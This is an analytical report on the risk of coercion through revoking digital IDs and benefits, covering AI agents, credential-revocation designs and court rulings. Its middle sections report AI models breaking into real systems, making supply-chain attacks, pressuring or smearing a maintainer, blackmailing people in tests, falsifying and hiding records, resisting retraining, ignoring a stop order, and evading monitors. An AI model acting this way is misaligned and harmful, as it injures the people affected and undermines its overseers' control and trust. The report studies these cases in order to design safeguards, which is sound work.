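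The first section's model can be used to estimate how long the agent would need to keep Nadia's benefit cut off. With the same added chance of a cutoff (0.6) and daily loss (50), and an appeal worth 500 to her, giving in is the better choice only if the cutoff would last more than 500 / (0.6 × 50), or about 17 days. If staff would restore her benefit within three days, refusing adds only 0.6 × 50 × 3 = 90 to her expected loss. But if she doesn't expect their help, she may give in anyway.

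An agent could get power over the record by any of three routes.

| Route | Where the power comes from | How the change would look to an auditor | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated authority | The issuer lets the agent change records | A routine update | Narrow permissions, human approval |
| Unauthorized access | A security flaw or stolen login details | An intrusion, if anyone notices it | Better security, or restoring the old records |
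| Pressure on an insider | A person who can change records | An authorised change by a member of staff | The person refuses or reports it |

### Authority that an issuer hands over

Delegation is the simplest route, because an agent that has been given access to a record breaks no rule by opening it. The agent may be allowed only to read files, or also to recommend decisions, make changes that a clerk must approve, or make changes alone. The last two may differ little in practice if the clerk has to approve hundreds of changes a day.

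*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) reports that developers are giving agents more tools and more permission to make decisions without human input. Its examples are an agent that runs an office shop at a profit and OpenClaw, software that gives personal agents broad permissions. These examples do not show how far banks or government agencies had gone by late 2026 in letting agents suspend accounts or benefits. The automated systems described in earlier sections mostly do not suspend anything themselves. India's ASTR, for instance, leaves disconnections to the phone companies.

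The combination of powers an office gives a single agent probably matters more than the number of agents it has. An agent that can suspend a benefit, write to the claimant and handle the appeal can use the suspension to make a demand and delay restoring the benefit. An agent that can only suspend benefits would have to rely on someone else to make the demand and delay the appeal.

### What happened when models broke into real systems

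In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four incidents in which Claude models entered outside organisations' systems. All four happened during hacking exercises in which a model has to retrieve hidden data from a practice computer. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

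In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. The model had recognised that the company was real but assumed, without checking, that it was part of the exercise. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to reach a security company's database. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it worked out that they were real. When Anthropic reran parts of that incident, the model usually carried on.

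Cutting a person off through an identity system mostly requires deleting their record, so the Opus 4.7 incident is relevant to anyone who runs a population register. But the models were looking for the hidden data and did not use the damage to coerce anyone. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to conceal evidence. It also considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic was assessing its own models, but it has given METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation, wide access to investigate the incidents.

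A break-in is also a poor basis for a lasting threat, because once the issuer discovers it, staff will distrust every change the intruder made. If an agent instead abuses its own approved account, staff have a harder job because they must separate its abusive changes from thousands of legitimate ones.

### Pressure on the person with access

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing models' hacking skills with internet access deliberately enabled. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. A human maintainer spotted the code and refused it, according to the AISI report quoted in Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*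 (2026). With its usual cyber safeguards turned off, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

A registry clerk is in much the same position as that maintainer. The agent lacks permission to make the change, so it tries to influence the person who has that permission. The case AISI describes is closer to deception than to coercion, because the fake accounts were meant to make the maintainer think other people wanted the code.

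An incident in February 2026 came closer to coercion. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the plotting software matplotlib, closed a code submission from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires a human who understands each change. The agent then published an article attacking his character. Shambaugh's own account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), describes the article as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code.

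The agent's operator later said anonymously that it was a social experiment. According to The Decoder, he said he had neither commissioned the article nor read it before publication. If so, the agent chose the method itself, though the operator has a reason to play down his part. The article punished a refusal that Shambaugh had already made. Under Nozick's conditions, it would count as a threat only if it conveyed that worse would follow or that accepting the code would end the attack. The agent also had power only over what it published, so Shambaugh could respond on his own blog, which would not have worked against a cancelled ID.

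### From blackmail in 2025 to the models of 2026

The best-known evidence that a model might make a threat comes from a 2025 experiment. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, quotes Anthropic's description of the scenario. Claude Opus 4 read emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

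Anthropic then tested 16 models and found the problem in other developers' models too. The companies and people in the tests were fictional. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reported that Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real deployments at the time, but also that the model misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace the behaviour mainly to gaps in safety training, nearly all of which had consisted of chats with no tool use. They think Claude treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AIs often do in fiction. As evidence, they report that in a related test the model misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

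Training on examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included good reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked equally well. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the test.

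This is real progress, but a zero on one test is weaker evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere if it trained on similar scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on such scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone, yet Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5. Running a benefits office would be an unfamiliar situation for most models.

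Lynch and colleagues looked for other failures in newer models. In one simulation, a founder who is closing his company asks an agent to tidy up a spreadsheet that lists a suspicious payment to himself. In all 20 runs, DeepSeek V4 altered company records in a way that could hide evidence. GPT-5.5 did so in 13 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. The models did this at the founder's request, not on their own initiative. But in another run, GPT-5.5 acted against him. It sent information from his files to a lawyer and, after he told it to stop taking actions, warned his investors.

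GPT-5.5 was right about the fictional founder. A benefits agent that suspected Nadia of fraud might also act on its own judgement and cut off her payments, but it could be wrong. The cutoff would be deliberate, and it would be coercive if the agent set conditions for restoring her payments.

Two models also hid what they had done. In 11 of 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with an AI experiment it had objected to. In one of those runs, it replaced a file so that the experiment had no effect, then reported that the experiment had completed normally. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs.

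A third experiment is the closest to eligibility decisions. Claude models had to label whether another AI had obeyed its instructions, after that AI had refused to help with surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI systems. When the prompt said the correct label would be used to train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86 percent of the time. When the prompt said the wrong label would be used that way instead, the model gave it 17 percent of the time. A model that falsifies records to avoid a consequence could help or harm Nadia, but the issuer could no longer trust the model's records.

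Simulations by Lynch and colleagues show that several current models will alter a record, and that a few will conceal the change. But the researchers searched for failures and adjusted some scenarios to particular models, so their figures cannot be used to rank models or predict how often this happens in practice.

### Knowing that a real person will be hurt

After the July incident, AISI examined whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had understood that the maintainer was real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the record of the incident up to the point where the model was about to submit its code. They added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise to the summary that served as the model's memory. Then they let the model continue while another program simulated the internet.

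Even with all 16 edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Yet when they asked it directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Of the six other models compared, all except Claude Opus 5.5 also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause harm.

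An agency learns little by asking an AI agent whether it would ever threaten a claimant, because the agent may say no and still make a threat halfway through a long task.

Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent. The other four did so in at most 1 percent. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers.

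These numbers are hard to interpret because the models may have acted differently than they would outside a test. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 percent of runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet. The newer Claude models, which did better, also suspected more often that they were being tested. As cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's own audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43 percent of transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped one of the model's choices. The figure does not show whether this made the model behave better or worse.

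None of these tests put a model in charge of a population register, a bank's customer accounts or a benefits system. They also did not measure whether a real person would give in to a model's threat, or whether the model would keep up the threat for weeks and restore access to those who obeyed. The AISI experiments covered only hacking exercises, where the task itself involves breaking into systems.

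### How likely is it to work?

The models in the real break-ins had no lasting motive. They were trying to finish an exercise, and each run took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Coercing Nadia would take more than two weeks on the numbers above, and the agent would have to keep track of her the whole time. But an office can supply that persistence by giving the agent the same target every morning and letting it keep notes on each case. The agent can then continue yesterday's threat without a lasting motive of its own.

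Narrow permissions are a stronger reason for doubt. If an agent can read Nadia's file but not change it, it has to break in or find a clerk who will help to change it. Practical obstacles do stop models. In AISI's simulations, they were the main reason Mythos 5 gave for not completing an attack, whereas several newer models mostly wrote that the attack was harmful or out of scope. Mythos 5 might therefore have gone further if the attack had been easier.

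The evidence on detection is mixed. AISI's activity began on 25 July, according to the technical paper that Willison quotes, and UK AISI's *Incident Report* says its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. Three days would be far too short for a threat against Nadia to work. But Anthropic's first search missed one of its incidents, from January 2026, and the company did not identify it until August.

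Monitoring has improved since then. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably catch this kind of behaviour. But another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught almost immediately if the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors.

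Those monitors look for things like hacking and sabotage. An agent that suspends a benefit with its own approved account may not set off an alarm, because suspending benefits is its job. To catch this, the monitor would have to detect that the reason was false or that the letter included a demand unrelated to eligibility.

The number of records an agent changes also matters. If it wrongly suspended 100,000 people and local offices could restore 500 a day, the last person would wait 200 days. But so many complaints would be hard to miss, and if the issuer had kept a reliable copy of the old records, it could restore everyone at once. Social Security took about two months to remove its false death entries, but its own commissioner had backed those, and an agent's unauthorised changes would have no such backing. A mass cutoff would therefore do a lot of harm quickly but probably give the agent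 little lasting leverage over individuals. A threat against one person would be easier to miss, just as a single targeted family would not stand out among Jharkhand's failed fingerprint scans.

The most uncertain premise is that a model doing ordinary administrative work would choose to threaten someone. An agency can look up what its agents are allowed to change and measure how long repairs take, but the model's choice is harder to predict. Models have made threats in fictional scenarios and harmed real people during hacking exercises, but work in a benefits office differs from both. The newest models have also mostly behaved better.

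In a more direct test, researchers would put a model in charge of a simulated benefits office for several simulated weeks and tell it to reduce the number of open appeals. They could then count how often it made someone's payments depend on dropping an appeal. A bad result would be easier to interpret than a good one, because a model that detected that it was being tested might behave better than it would in a real benefits office.

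## Which technical designs limit tracking and cutoffs?

A digital wallet can keep the issuer from seeing where Nadia uses her ID, but the issuer can still invalidate it. Engineers have done much more to limit tracking than to limit invalidation.

Mayrhofer, Roland and colleagues (2025), in *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World*, point out that whoever runs a central identity database can always monitor how people use their data, change the data or block its use. Their design, Digidow, gives each person a "personal identity agent", a program on a phone, home server or rented cloud server that controls what data to release. But a border gate still requires facts signed by a trusted authority, and Mayrhofer and colleagues treat trust in issuers as separate from control over use. If the authority won't sign, a traveler's agent can't provide the facts the gate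 requires. The design is also at an early stage, and they have formally verified that the protocol meets its security goals but not yet that it meets its privacy goals.

### How a service checks a wallet credential

Suppose that Nadia's work permit is a credential in her phone's wallet, and a new employer asks to see it.

1. Beforehand, the immigration agency confirmed who she was. Her phone created a pair of linked numbers called keys, kept the private key in a protected chip and gave the agency the public one.
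2. The agency wrote a credential with her details, her public key and an expiry date, and signed it with its own private key. Anyone can check that signature, but only the agency can produce it.
3. The employer's software now sends her phone a random number. If Nadia agrees, the phone signs the number and returns it with the permit.
4. The software looks up the agency's public key in a registry and checks that nobody has altered the permit. It also checks the signature on the random number, which shows that the permit came from Nadia's phone and not from someone who had copied it.
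5. The software checks that the permit has not expired and that the agency has not revoked it.

The agency takes no part in steps 3 and 4, so it does not learn that Nadia has applied for a job. It might learn this in step 5, depending on how the employer checks for revocation.

A revoked permit still has a valid signature and passes step 4. The employer turns Nadia away only because the rules require it to check the permit's status. The power an issuer gains from revocation therefore depends on which services have to check status, and how often.

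### Proving her age and nothing else

Nadia also wants to buy wine. The shop needs to know only that she is over 18, but a plastic card reveals much more. *Thoughts on solving modern identity challenges* (2025), by MATTR, a company that sells digital credential software, notes that the barcode on most US driving licences gives anyone who scans it the holder's name, address, birth date and licence number.

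With selective disclosure, Nadia can reveal one fact from a credential and hide the rest. A common method uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string that can be reversed only by guessing the text. For each fact about Nadia, the agency adds a random number, hashes the two together and puts the result on a list. It then signs the list. In the shop, her phone sends the signed list, the fact "over 18: yes" and its random number. The shop's software hashes the fact and the number together and finds the result on the list, but it can't read the other entries. If the agency hadn't added random numbers, the shop could work out her birth date by hashing every date in the past hundred years, only about 36,500 guesses.

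This does not yet give Nadia unlinkability, meaning that nobody can tell that two uses of a credential came from the same person. If she shows the same signed list to the wine shop and to a clinic, they can compare records and discover that both served the same person. To prevent this, the agency can issue a batch of, say, 50 copies with different random numbers and keys, and the phone can use each copy once. Switzerland's Federal Office of Justice lists both selective disclosure and batch issuance among the features of the country's planned e-ID. Batches prevent the shop and the clinic from matching her visits, but the agency could still identify her if it kept a record of the copies and the shop sent one back.

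A zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of proving that a statement is true without revealing the evidence for it, removes this weakness too. Nadia's phone proves that it holds a credential with a valid signature from the agency and a birth date at least 18 years ago, but sends neither the signature nor the date. Each proof looks different, so the agency and the shop cannot use it to identify her even if they work together. They might still identify her through a security camera or her bank card.

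The proof also has to show that the credential hasn't been revoked. If the shop checked this by looking up a serial number, the number would identify her again. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *An Analysis of Revocation Schemes for Verifiable Credentials* describes cryptographic methods for avoiding this. In one, the phone proves that its credential is among the valid ones without showing which one it is. If the agency revokes the credential, the phone can no longer produce the proof, and the shop refuses her without learning her name.

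### Three ways to check for revocation

The simplest way to check is a live query, in which the employer's software asks the agency about Nadia's permit while she waits.

Alternatively, the agency can publish a status list. In its simplest form, this is a row of ones and zeros, one for each credential. Nadia's permit contains the list's web address and her position in the list, perhaps 48,213. The employer downloads the whole list and looks up that position. A list for 100,000 permits takes 12.5 kilobytes, less than a small photograph.

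A third option is to issue credentials that expire quickly, perhaps after a day, and have the phone renew them automatically. Services then check only the expiry date. If the agency wants to cut Nadia off, it stops renewing her credentials.

| Method | What the issuer learns | How fast it can cut someone off | What happens offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live query | Who used which credential, where and when | At the next check | The check fails, unless the service agrees to skip it |
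| Status list | That a service downloaded a list covering many people | When the service next downloads the list | The service can use its last copy until that expires |
| Short-lived credential | When the phone renews, but not where Nadia uses it | When the current credential expires | It works until it expires, then the phone must go online |

A status list protects Nadia only if many other people are on it. The Decentralized Identity Foundation calls this "herd privacy". An issuer could track her by giving her a list of her own, because every download of that list would reveal that someone was checking her permit. Outsiders could detect this by checking the length of the lists.

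Short-lived credentials can make a deliberate cutoff harder to detect. To revoke Nadia's credential on a status list, somebody has to change an entry, which leaves evidence. But if the agency doesn't renew her credential, there may be no entry to find, and she may think her phone is broken. An outage at the agency would also cut off everybody whose credential expired before the repair.

*Comparison of Credential Status Mechanisms for the Digital Wallet* noted in 2025 that the newer wallet standards lacked either implementations or the security analysis designers need to choose between them.

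The choice affects tracking a lot but leverage only a little. In the first section's model, a threat's strength depends on how many days Nadia would be without access, so it matters little whether the cutoff starts immediately or a day later. An irrevocable one-year permit would help her much more, because she would have up to a year to fight a wrongful decision. But a thief who stole her phone and could unlock it would also be able to use the permit for up to a year.

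### The dispute over "No Phone Home"

On 2 June 2025, civil liberties groups and security experts released a statement against identity systems that contact the issuer whenever someone uses an ID (Sporny, 2025). The signatories include the American Civil Liberties Union and the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. According to Commsrisk's *Experts and NGOs Back ‘No Phone Home’ Campaign Against Digital ID*, they want systems built "without the technological ability for authorities to track" when or where people use their identity. StateScoop reports that some government officials and lawmakers also backed the campaign.

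They mainly objected to one optional feature in ISO/IEC 18013-5, the international standard for mobile driving licences. Normally, these licences use "device retrieval", in which the phone sends data straight to the reader. The standard also allows "server retrieval". Biometric Update quotes Andrew Hughes, a member of the standards committee, as saying that the phone then gives the reader an access token, which the reader uses to collect the data from the issuing authority. The authority could log every use. According to Dock Labs, another credential company, Hughes said the committee included the feature because there was once no clear way to use such a licence online, and it feared that each jurisdiction would invent a worse method.

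Looker (2025), who works at MATTR, supported the campaign's aim but thought it misdescribed the risk. He wrote that a government could not simply "flip a switch", because the software on people's phones and the services' readers would also have to support server retrieval. He added that rival standards can leak information too. For instance, an issuer could put a unique web address in each credential and see when a service looks it up.

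In the message that Looker was answering, Sporny argued that some companies would build the feature and win government contracts. He added that if nobody had implemented it, as committee members said, that was a perfect reason to remove it. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Nearly 100 Experts Are Saying "No Phone Home"* similarly argues that a policy against tracking can change in an emergency or after an election, but officials cannot use a tracking feature that does not exist.

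Looker is right that the issuer needs cooperation from wallet apps and banks. But a government that approves the apps and regulates the banks could probably require them to cooperate, so this protection is weaker than it sounds. MATTR also rightly notes that plastic cards are so easy to forge that businesses increasingly check them with the issuer. A digital licence that works offline could reduce those checks.

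The critics have won part of what they wanted. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents licensing agencies, has prohibited server retrieval. According to Dock Labs, the committee plans to move the feature out of the core standard into a separate document. ISO lists the new edition of the standard as a draft.

Removing server retrieval would make it harder for an official to use Nadia's ID to learn whether she had obeyed him, but it wouldn't stop him from revoking the ID. Blockchain Commons, which signed the statement, quotes Sporny as saying that downloading a status list is nowhere near as bad as phoning home. He is right about tracking, but an official can still use the list to cut her off.

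Biometric Update's *ISO’s mDL standard can’t guarantee issuer trustworthiness* reports that some people who work on standards are frustrated because they think the critics' real worry is whether people can trust the issuer and the law behind it. They seem largely right about cutoffs, but designers can still make it harder for an issuer to act alone.

### Making revocation harder to abuse

One approach is to have several independent ID issuers. If Nadia's bank accepts an ID from any of three, she can lose one and keep her account. This works only if the other two issuers don't copy the first one's decisions, and it can't work for documents such as work permits, which only the state can grant. It may also be unpopular. *Switzerland's Trek Toward a National Digital Identity System* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) reports that 64 percent of Swiss voters rejected an e-ID law in 2021,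 citing concerns that it handed operations to private companies. Woodruff and colleagues likewise rate legal ID as less risky when a government provides it than when a company does.

A government can also give each person a separate identifier for each type of service. Austria derives different numbers for areas such as tax and health from one protected source number. A clerk who wants to extend a tax penalty to health services can't find the person's health record just by searching for their tax number. But if someone logs in to both services with one credential, revoking it still blocks access to both.

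Another possibility is to require approval from two bodies. A written rule might not have stopped Social Security's technical staff, who had access to the database. In a stronger, cryptographic version, the agency and an independent board each hold a signing key, and services accept a new status list only if it carries both signatures. An administrator could still edit the agency's copy, but banks and employers would ignore the edited list.

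Caps limit how many records an agency can invalidate in a given period, and waiting periods give people time to object. If credentials are short-lived, these limits must also cover refusals to renew, or the agency can avoid them by letting credentials expire.

Finally, a tamper-evident log makes later changes hard to hide. Each entry includes a hash of the entry before it, so altering an old entry changes every later hash. Outsiders who keep copies of the latest hash will notice the change. Such a log would help against the quiet deletions that iStories reported were possible in Russia's call-up register. It doesn't show whether an entry was true when someone made it, so even a perfect log at Social Security would have preserved 6,231 false death records.

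### A request to invalidate 6,000 records

Suppose that Nadia's country adopts these rules for any record that an agency wants to invalidate without the holder's request:

- the agency may invalidate up to 200 records a month on its own;
- for more than that, an independent board must approve the list after checking 50 random records against the evidence;
- in either case, the agency must notify the people affected and wait 14 days, during which they can object.

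The interior ministry asks the agency to invalidate 6,000 records by tomorrow. Its staff cannot do it, even on their director's orders, because services will reject a list without the board's signature. If the agency splits the request into batches of 200 to avoid the board, it will need 30 months.

If a tenth of the 6,000 records are wrong, the chance that the board's sample of 50 contains no errors is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5 percent. The board will almost certainly find a problem and send the list back, much as Schofield did after checking 25 names. But if only 60 records are wrong, or 1 percent, the chance of missing them all is about 60 percent. And if an official has slipped Nadia's name into an otherwise accurate list, the board has less than a 1 percent chance of drawing her record.

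Nadia's best protection is therefore the notice. If she can show within 14 days that the agency is wrong, she loses no pay and the threat doesn't work. The notice has to cover small requests too, because an official who wants to silence one person will stay far below the cap.

The cap also has to count only deaths entered without a death certificate or other required evidence. Such a cap would have stopped the 6,231 names on the first Social Security list. A cap on all death entries would not have, because about three million people die in the United States each year, or more than 8,000 a day, so the list was smaller than a normal day's deaths.

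Rules like these should also restrain an AI agent that works for the agency, provided the agent cannot use the board's key. They would probably be much weaker if the board used the same model to review the list, since two copies could easily make the same mistake. They would also fail if the ministry could replace the board's members at short notice.

### Stolen credentials and Estonia's 2017 suspension

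Sometimes an issuer has to revoke credentials quickly. If a thief can use Nadia's phone to take out loans in her name, she will not want the agency to wait 14 days before revoking her credential. She can waive the delay by requesting the revocation herself, but she may not know about the theft.

Estonia faced this problem on a national scale. Its ID cards contain a chip with private keys, which people use to log in to services and sign contracts. In August 2017, researchers warned the government that a flaw in the chips made it possible to calculate a card's private key from its public one. The flaw affected about 760,000 cards in a country of 1.3 million people. In early November the government suspended the digital certificates on all of them, which would have taken more than 300 years under the cap in the example above.

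The suspension seems to have done limited harm because people had alternatives. They could update their cards online or at a service point, and the physical cards remained valid for travel and as identification in person. People with Mobile-ID, which uses a phone's SIM card, could still log in. Nobody is known to have exploited the flaw. The government also had about two months to prepare, which it might not have had if criminals had found the flaw first.

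Estonia suspended credentials but did not change people's entries in the population register. A rule on revocation could make the same distinction. An agency could suspend a credential at once if it suspected theft, as long as it issued a replacement within, say, three days. A decision that Nadia no longer had the right to work would have to go through the slower process.

A dishonest official could still report a complainant's phone as stolen. But she loses 50 a day without it, so a three-day suspension would cost her 150, much less than the 500 her complaint is worth to her. He could report the phone again the following week, so the rule would also have to limit repeated suspensions of the same person.

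Planned mass revocations also need an exemption. Rauschenbach (2025), in *Elektronische Identität und Vertrauensinfrastruktur*, describes a Swiss plan to test e-IDs with about 40,000 federal employees and then revoke them all before the law takes effect. That mass cutoff would be harmless, but a controller could misuse any such exemption, so each one should cover only a named batch of e-IDs and then expire.

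### What Estonia, the EU and Switzerland have built

Estonia has the most experience of the three. Its agencies have exchanged data through X-Road since 2001. Each agency keeps its own database. When one needs a fact from another, its server sends an encrypted request directly to the other's server, and both keep signed logs. No central operator reads the traffic, and for many kinds of personal data, people can check online which agencies have looked up theirs.

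These protections have worked at national scale for years, but they mostly help after the fact. Nadia could find out that a police officer had looked at her file, but she couldn't necessarily prevent it. Estonia also gives each resident a single personal code, which makes records easy to join. If someone falsely recorded her as dead in the population register, other agencies would receive the error through X-Road as easily as a correct entry.

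Official claims of success also need careful reading. New Design Congress quotes a 2014 statement by Helar Laasik that there had been "no fraud in 12 years" and contrasts it with the money laundering that Estonia's financial regulator was uncovering at a Danske Bank branch. The laundering doesn't show that anyone had forged an Estonian ID, but it is a reason to ask what officials mean by "fraud" in such claims.

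The European Union's wallet has strong protections on paper. Its regulation requires a design that keeps issuers from tracking how people use their credentials and lets people reveal only some of the data in them. The technical blueprint allows issuers to choose between credentials that last no more than 24 hours and various kinds of status list. It also lets the wallet app's provider revoke the whole wallet, for instance if it is no longer secure, so a second body besides the issuer can cut someone off.

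Services will have to register and declare what data they want. According to the German computer magazine c't (2026), registered services receive a certificate that lets the wallet detect requests for undeclared data. Whether software should enforce the declarations was long disputed, and a committee of member states ruled on the certificates only on 18 June 2026.

Few people can use these designs yet. Every EU member state must offer a wallet by 24 December 2026, but Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that only three of the 27 had delivered one. Germany's parliament cleared the way for its wallet in October, according to WinFuture's *Mit dem Ausweis ins Netz* (2026). In Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026), a Latvian official said that practically no country would meet the deadline and that the European Commission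 was still working on certification requirements. The Euronews and Daily Baltic reports may differ because a country can release an app before anyone can certify it. Digital rights groups warn that the safeguards are not ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026).

Switzerland redesigned its e-ID after the 2021 vote, with the state as issuer, and 50.4 percent of voters approved the new version in September 2025. According to fidentity, a company that offers identity checks, a customer can prove that they are over 18 without showing their full birth date. The service then reads a signed status list to check that the credential is still valid, without asking the issuer. According to the documentation for swiyu, the government infrastructure for the e-ID, the status information cannot reveal who holds a credential. Issuers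 can revoke or suspend credentials and reactivate suspended ones. A federal IT office runs the registry that holds the lists, so the government would both issue the e-ID and host its status list. It could presumably see which services download a list, but not whom they are checking.

The Swiss have tested this infrastructure in public for more than a year, but nobody has a real e-ID yet. The Federal Office of Justice's *New Timeline for the Introduction of the e-ID and the Trust Infrastructure* (2026) postponed the launch without a new date because of recent advances in AI. The office wants to make it harder to plant malware on people's phones and easier to detect deepfakes when someone applies online. The infrastructure is due to start in the first half of 2027, so its first credential may be something other than the e-ID, such as a driving licence.

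The Swiss rights group Digitale Gesellschaft campaigned for the e-ID but warned about online issuance from the beginning. In *Jetzt E-ID sicher einführen statt weiter warten* (2026), the group proposes starting with in-person issuance and demands that the e-ID not stay permanently tied to the operating systems of large technology companies. Such a tie matters for cutoffs as well as privacy. A sanctioned judge at the International Criminal Court lost her Google account, and if a wallet ran only on phones that depended on such an account, an American company could in effect disable a Swiss ID.

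| System | Main protection | How far anyone has shown that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia's X-Road | Direct, logged exchange between agencies | In national use since 2001 |
| Estonia's ID card | Alternatives when the state suspends cards | Coped with about 760,000 suspensions in 2017 |
| EU wallet | Selective disclosure, limits on tracking and on services' requests | Specified; three countries had delivered a wallet by September 2026 |
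| Swiss e-ID | State-run status lists that do not identify holders | Public tests only |

The protections in the table mainly concern privacy and security. None of them requires an independent body to approve a revocation.

### When the database behind the wallet changes

Even a perfect wallet would not help Nadia if the welfare office removed her from its list of people entitled to child benefit. She could prove who she was, but the office would still refuse to pay. A wallet would not have helped Bismillah Bee in Telangana either, because the error was about a car, not her identity. It also would not have helped the immigrants whom Social Security relabelled as "unverified", because that label concerned their status.

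An office could issue Nadia a signed credential stating that she is entitled to the benefit. But it pays her every month and would want to confirm that she still qualified, so it would check its database or the credential's status. In both cases, whether she is paid would depend on the office's latest entry.

She could still prove what the office had said about her in January, because the signature on an old credential remains valid after the issuer deletes the record. The office might ignore this proof, but a court or a foreign government could accept it. When Nicaragua removed exiles from its civil registry, a signed digital birth certificate could have helped them prove to Spain who they were, if someone outside Nicaragua had kept a copy of the registry's public key.

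## Which laws and institutions have stopped or reversed cutoffs?

A judge can order the welfare office to put Nadia back on its list, which a wallet cannot do. How much this helps depends on when the order comes. She loses nothing if it comes before the cutoff. The first Canadian ruling on frozen accounts came two years after the freeze. A ruling that late may protect other people, but Nadia would have had to decide long before then whether to give in.

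Before anyone is cut off, judges can also stop a government from making one ID compulsory. Courts in Jamaica, Kenya and India have done this to different degrees, and the governments then tried again in different ways.

### Three rulings on compulsory ID

Jamaica's Supreme Court intervened at the earliest stage, before the government had begun enrolling the population. A 2017 law would have required every resident to register and hand over biometric data, and made it an offence to refuse. Julian Robinson, an opposition member of parliament, challenged the law, and in April 2019 three judges struck down all of it, holding that compulsory registration violated the constitutional right to privacy. In 2021 parliament passed a replacement that made enrolment voluntary. India's Aadhaar was voluntary at first too, so Jamaicans could still come to depend on the new ID if enough banks and offices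 expect it.

Kenya's courts have mostly objected to how the government introduced its ID. They did rule out collecting people's DNA and GPS coordinates as too intrusive, according to Afronomicslaw (2022). But the government went ahead with the rest of the plan, and in November 2020 the interior ministry ordered the rollout of "Huduma" cards. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *How the Kenyan High Court (temporarily) struck down the national digital ID*, the objection was based on Kenya's Data Protection Act, which requires an impact assessment before any use of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The challengers said the ministry had not done one.

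In *Republic v Joe Mucheru* (2021), the High Court of Kenya agreed and quashed the rollout, 11 months after the ministry's order. By then officials had issued more than 10 million cards and spent 10 billion shillings (about 90 million US dollars), according to Biometric Update's *Kenya's digital ID ruled illegal until data protection impact assessment completed*. The government asked the Court of Appeal to suspend the ruling, but the judges refused, partly because the government was already complying, according to The Standard's *Court dismisses plea to roll out Huduma Namba over data safety*.

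The government then designed a successor, Maisha Namba. In December 2023 the High Court halted that project too, again for lack of an impact assessment, according to Biometric Update's *History repeats with Kenyan High Court blocking Maisha Namba*. The court lifted the halt in 2024, and the government went on issuing the cards.

An impact assessment makes officials write down what could go wrong and how they will prevent it, but they can write a good report and then ignore it. Sania and colleagues call accountability processes that nobody meaningfully enforces "symbolic safeguards." Kenya's assessment requirement was more than symbolic, since judges twice stopped a national project over it, but it could only delay a government willing to do the paperwork.

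India's Supreme Court had a harder decision, because more than a billion people already had an Aadhaar number. It ruled on *Justice K. S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) v. Union of India* on 26 September 2018, six years after the 2012 petition. The court asked whether the Aadhaar law had a legitimate goal, whether it was a suitable way to reach it, whether a less restrictive method would have worked equally well, and whether its effects on people were disproportionate. The majority found that the law passed. It accepted that Aadhaar "virtually becomes compulsory" for anyone who needs welfare, but thought that getting food and work to poor people justified this.

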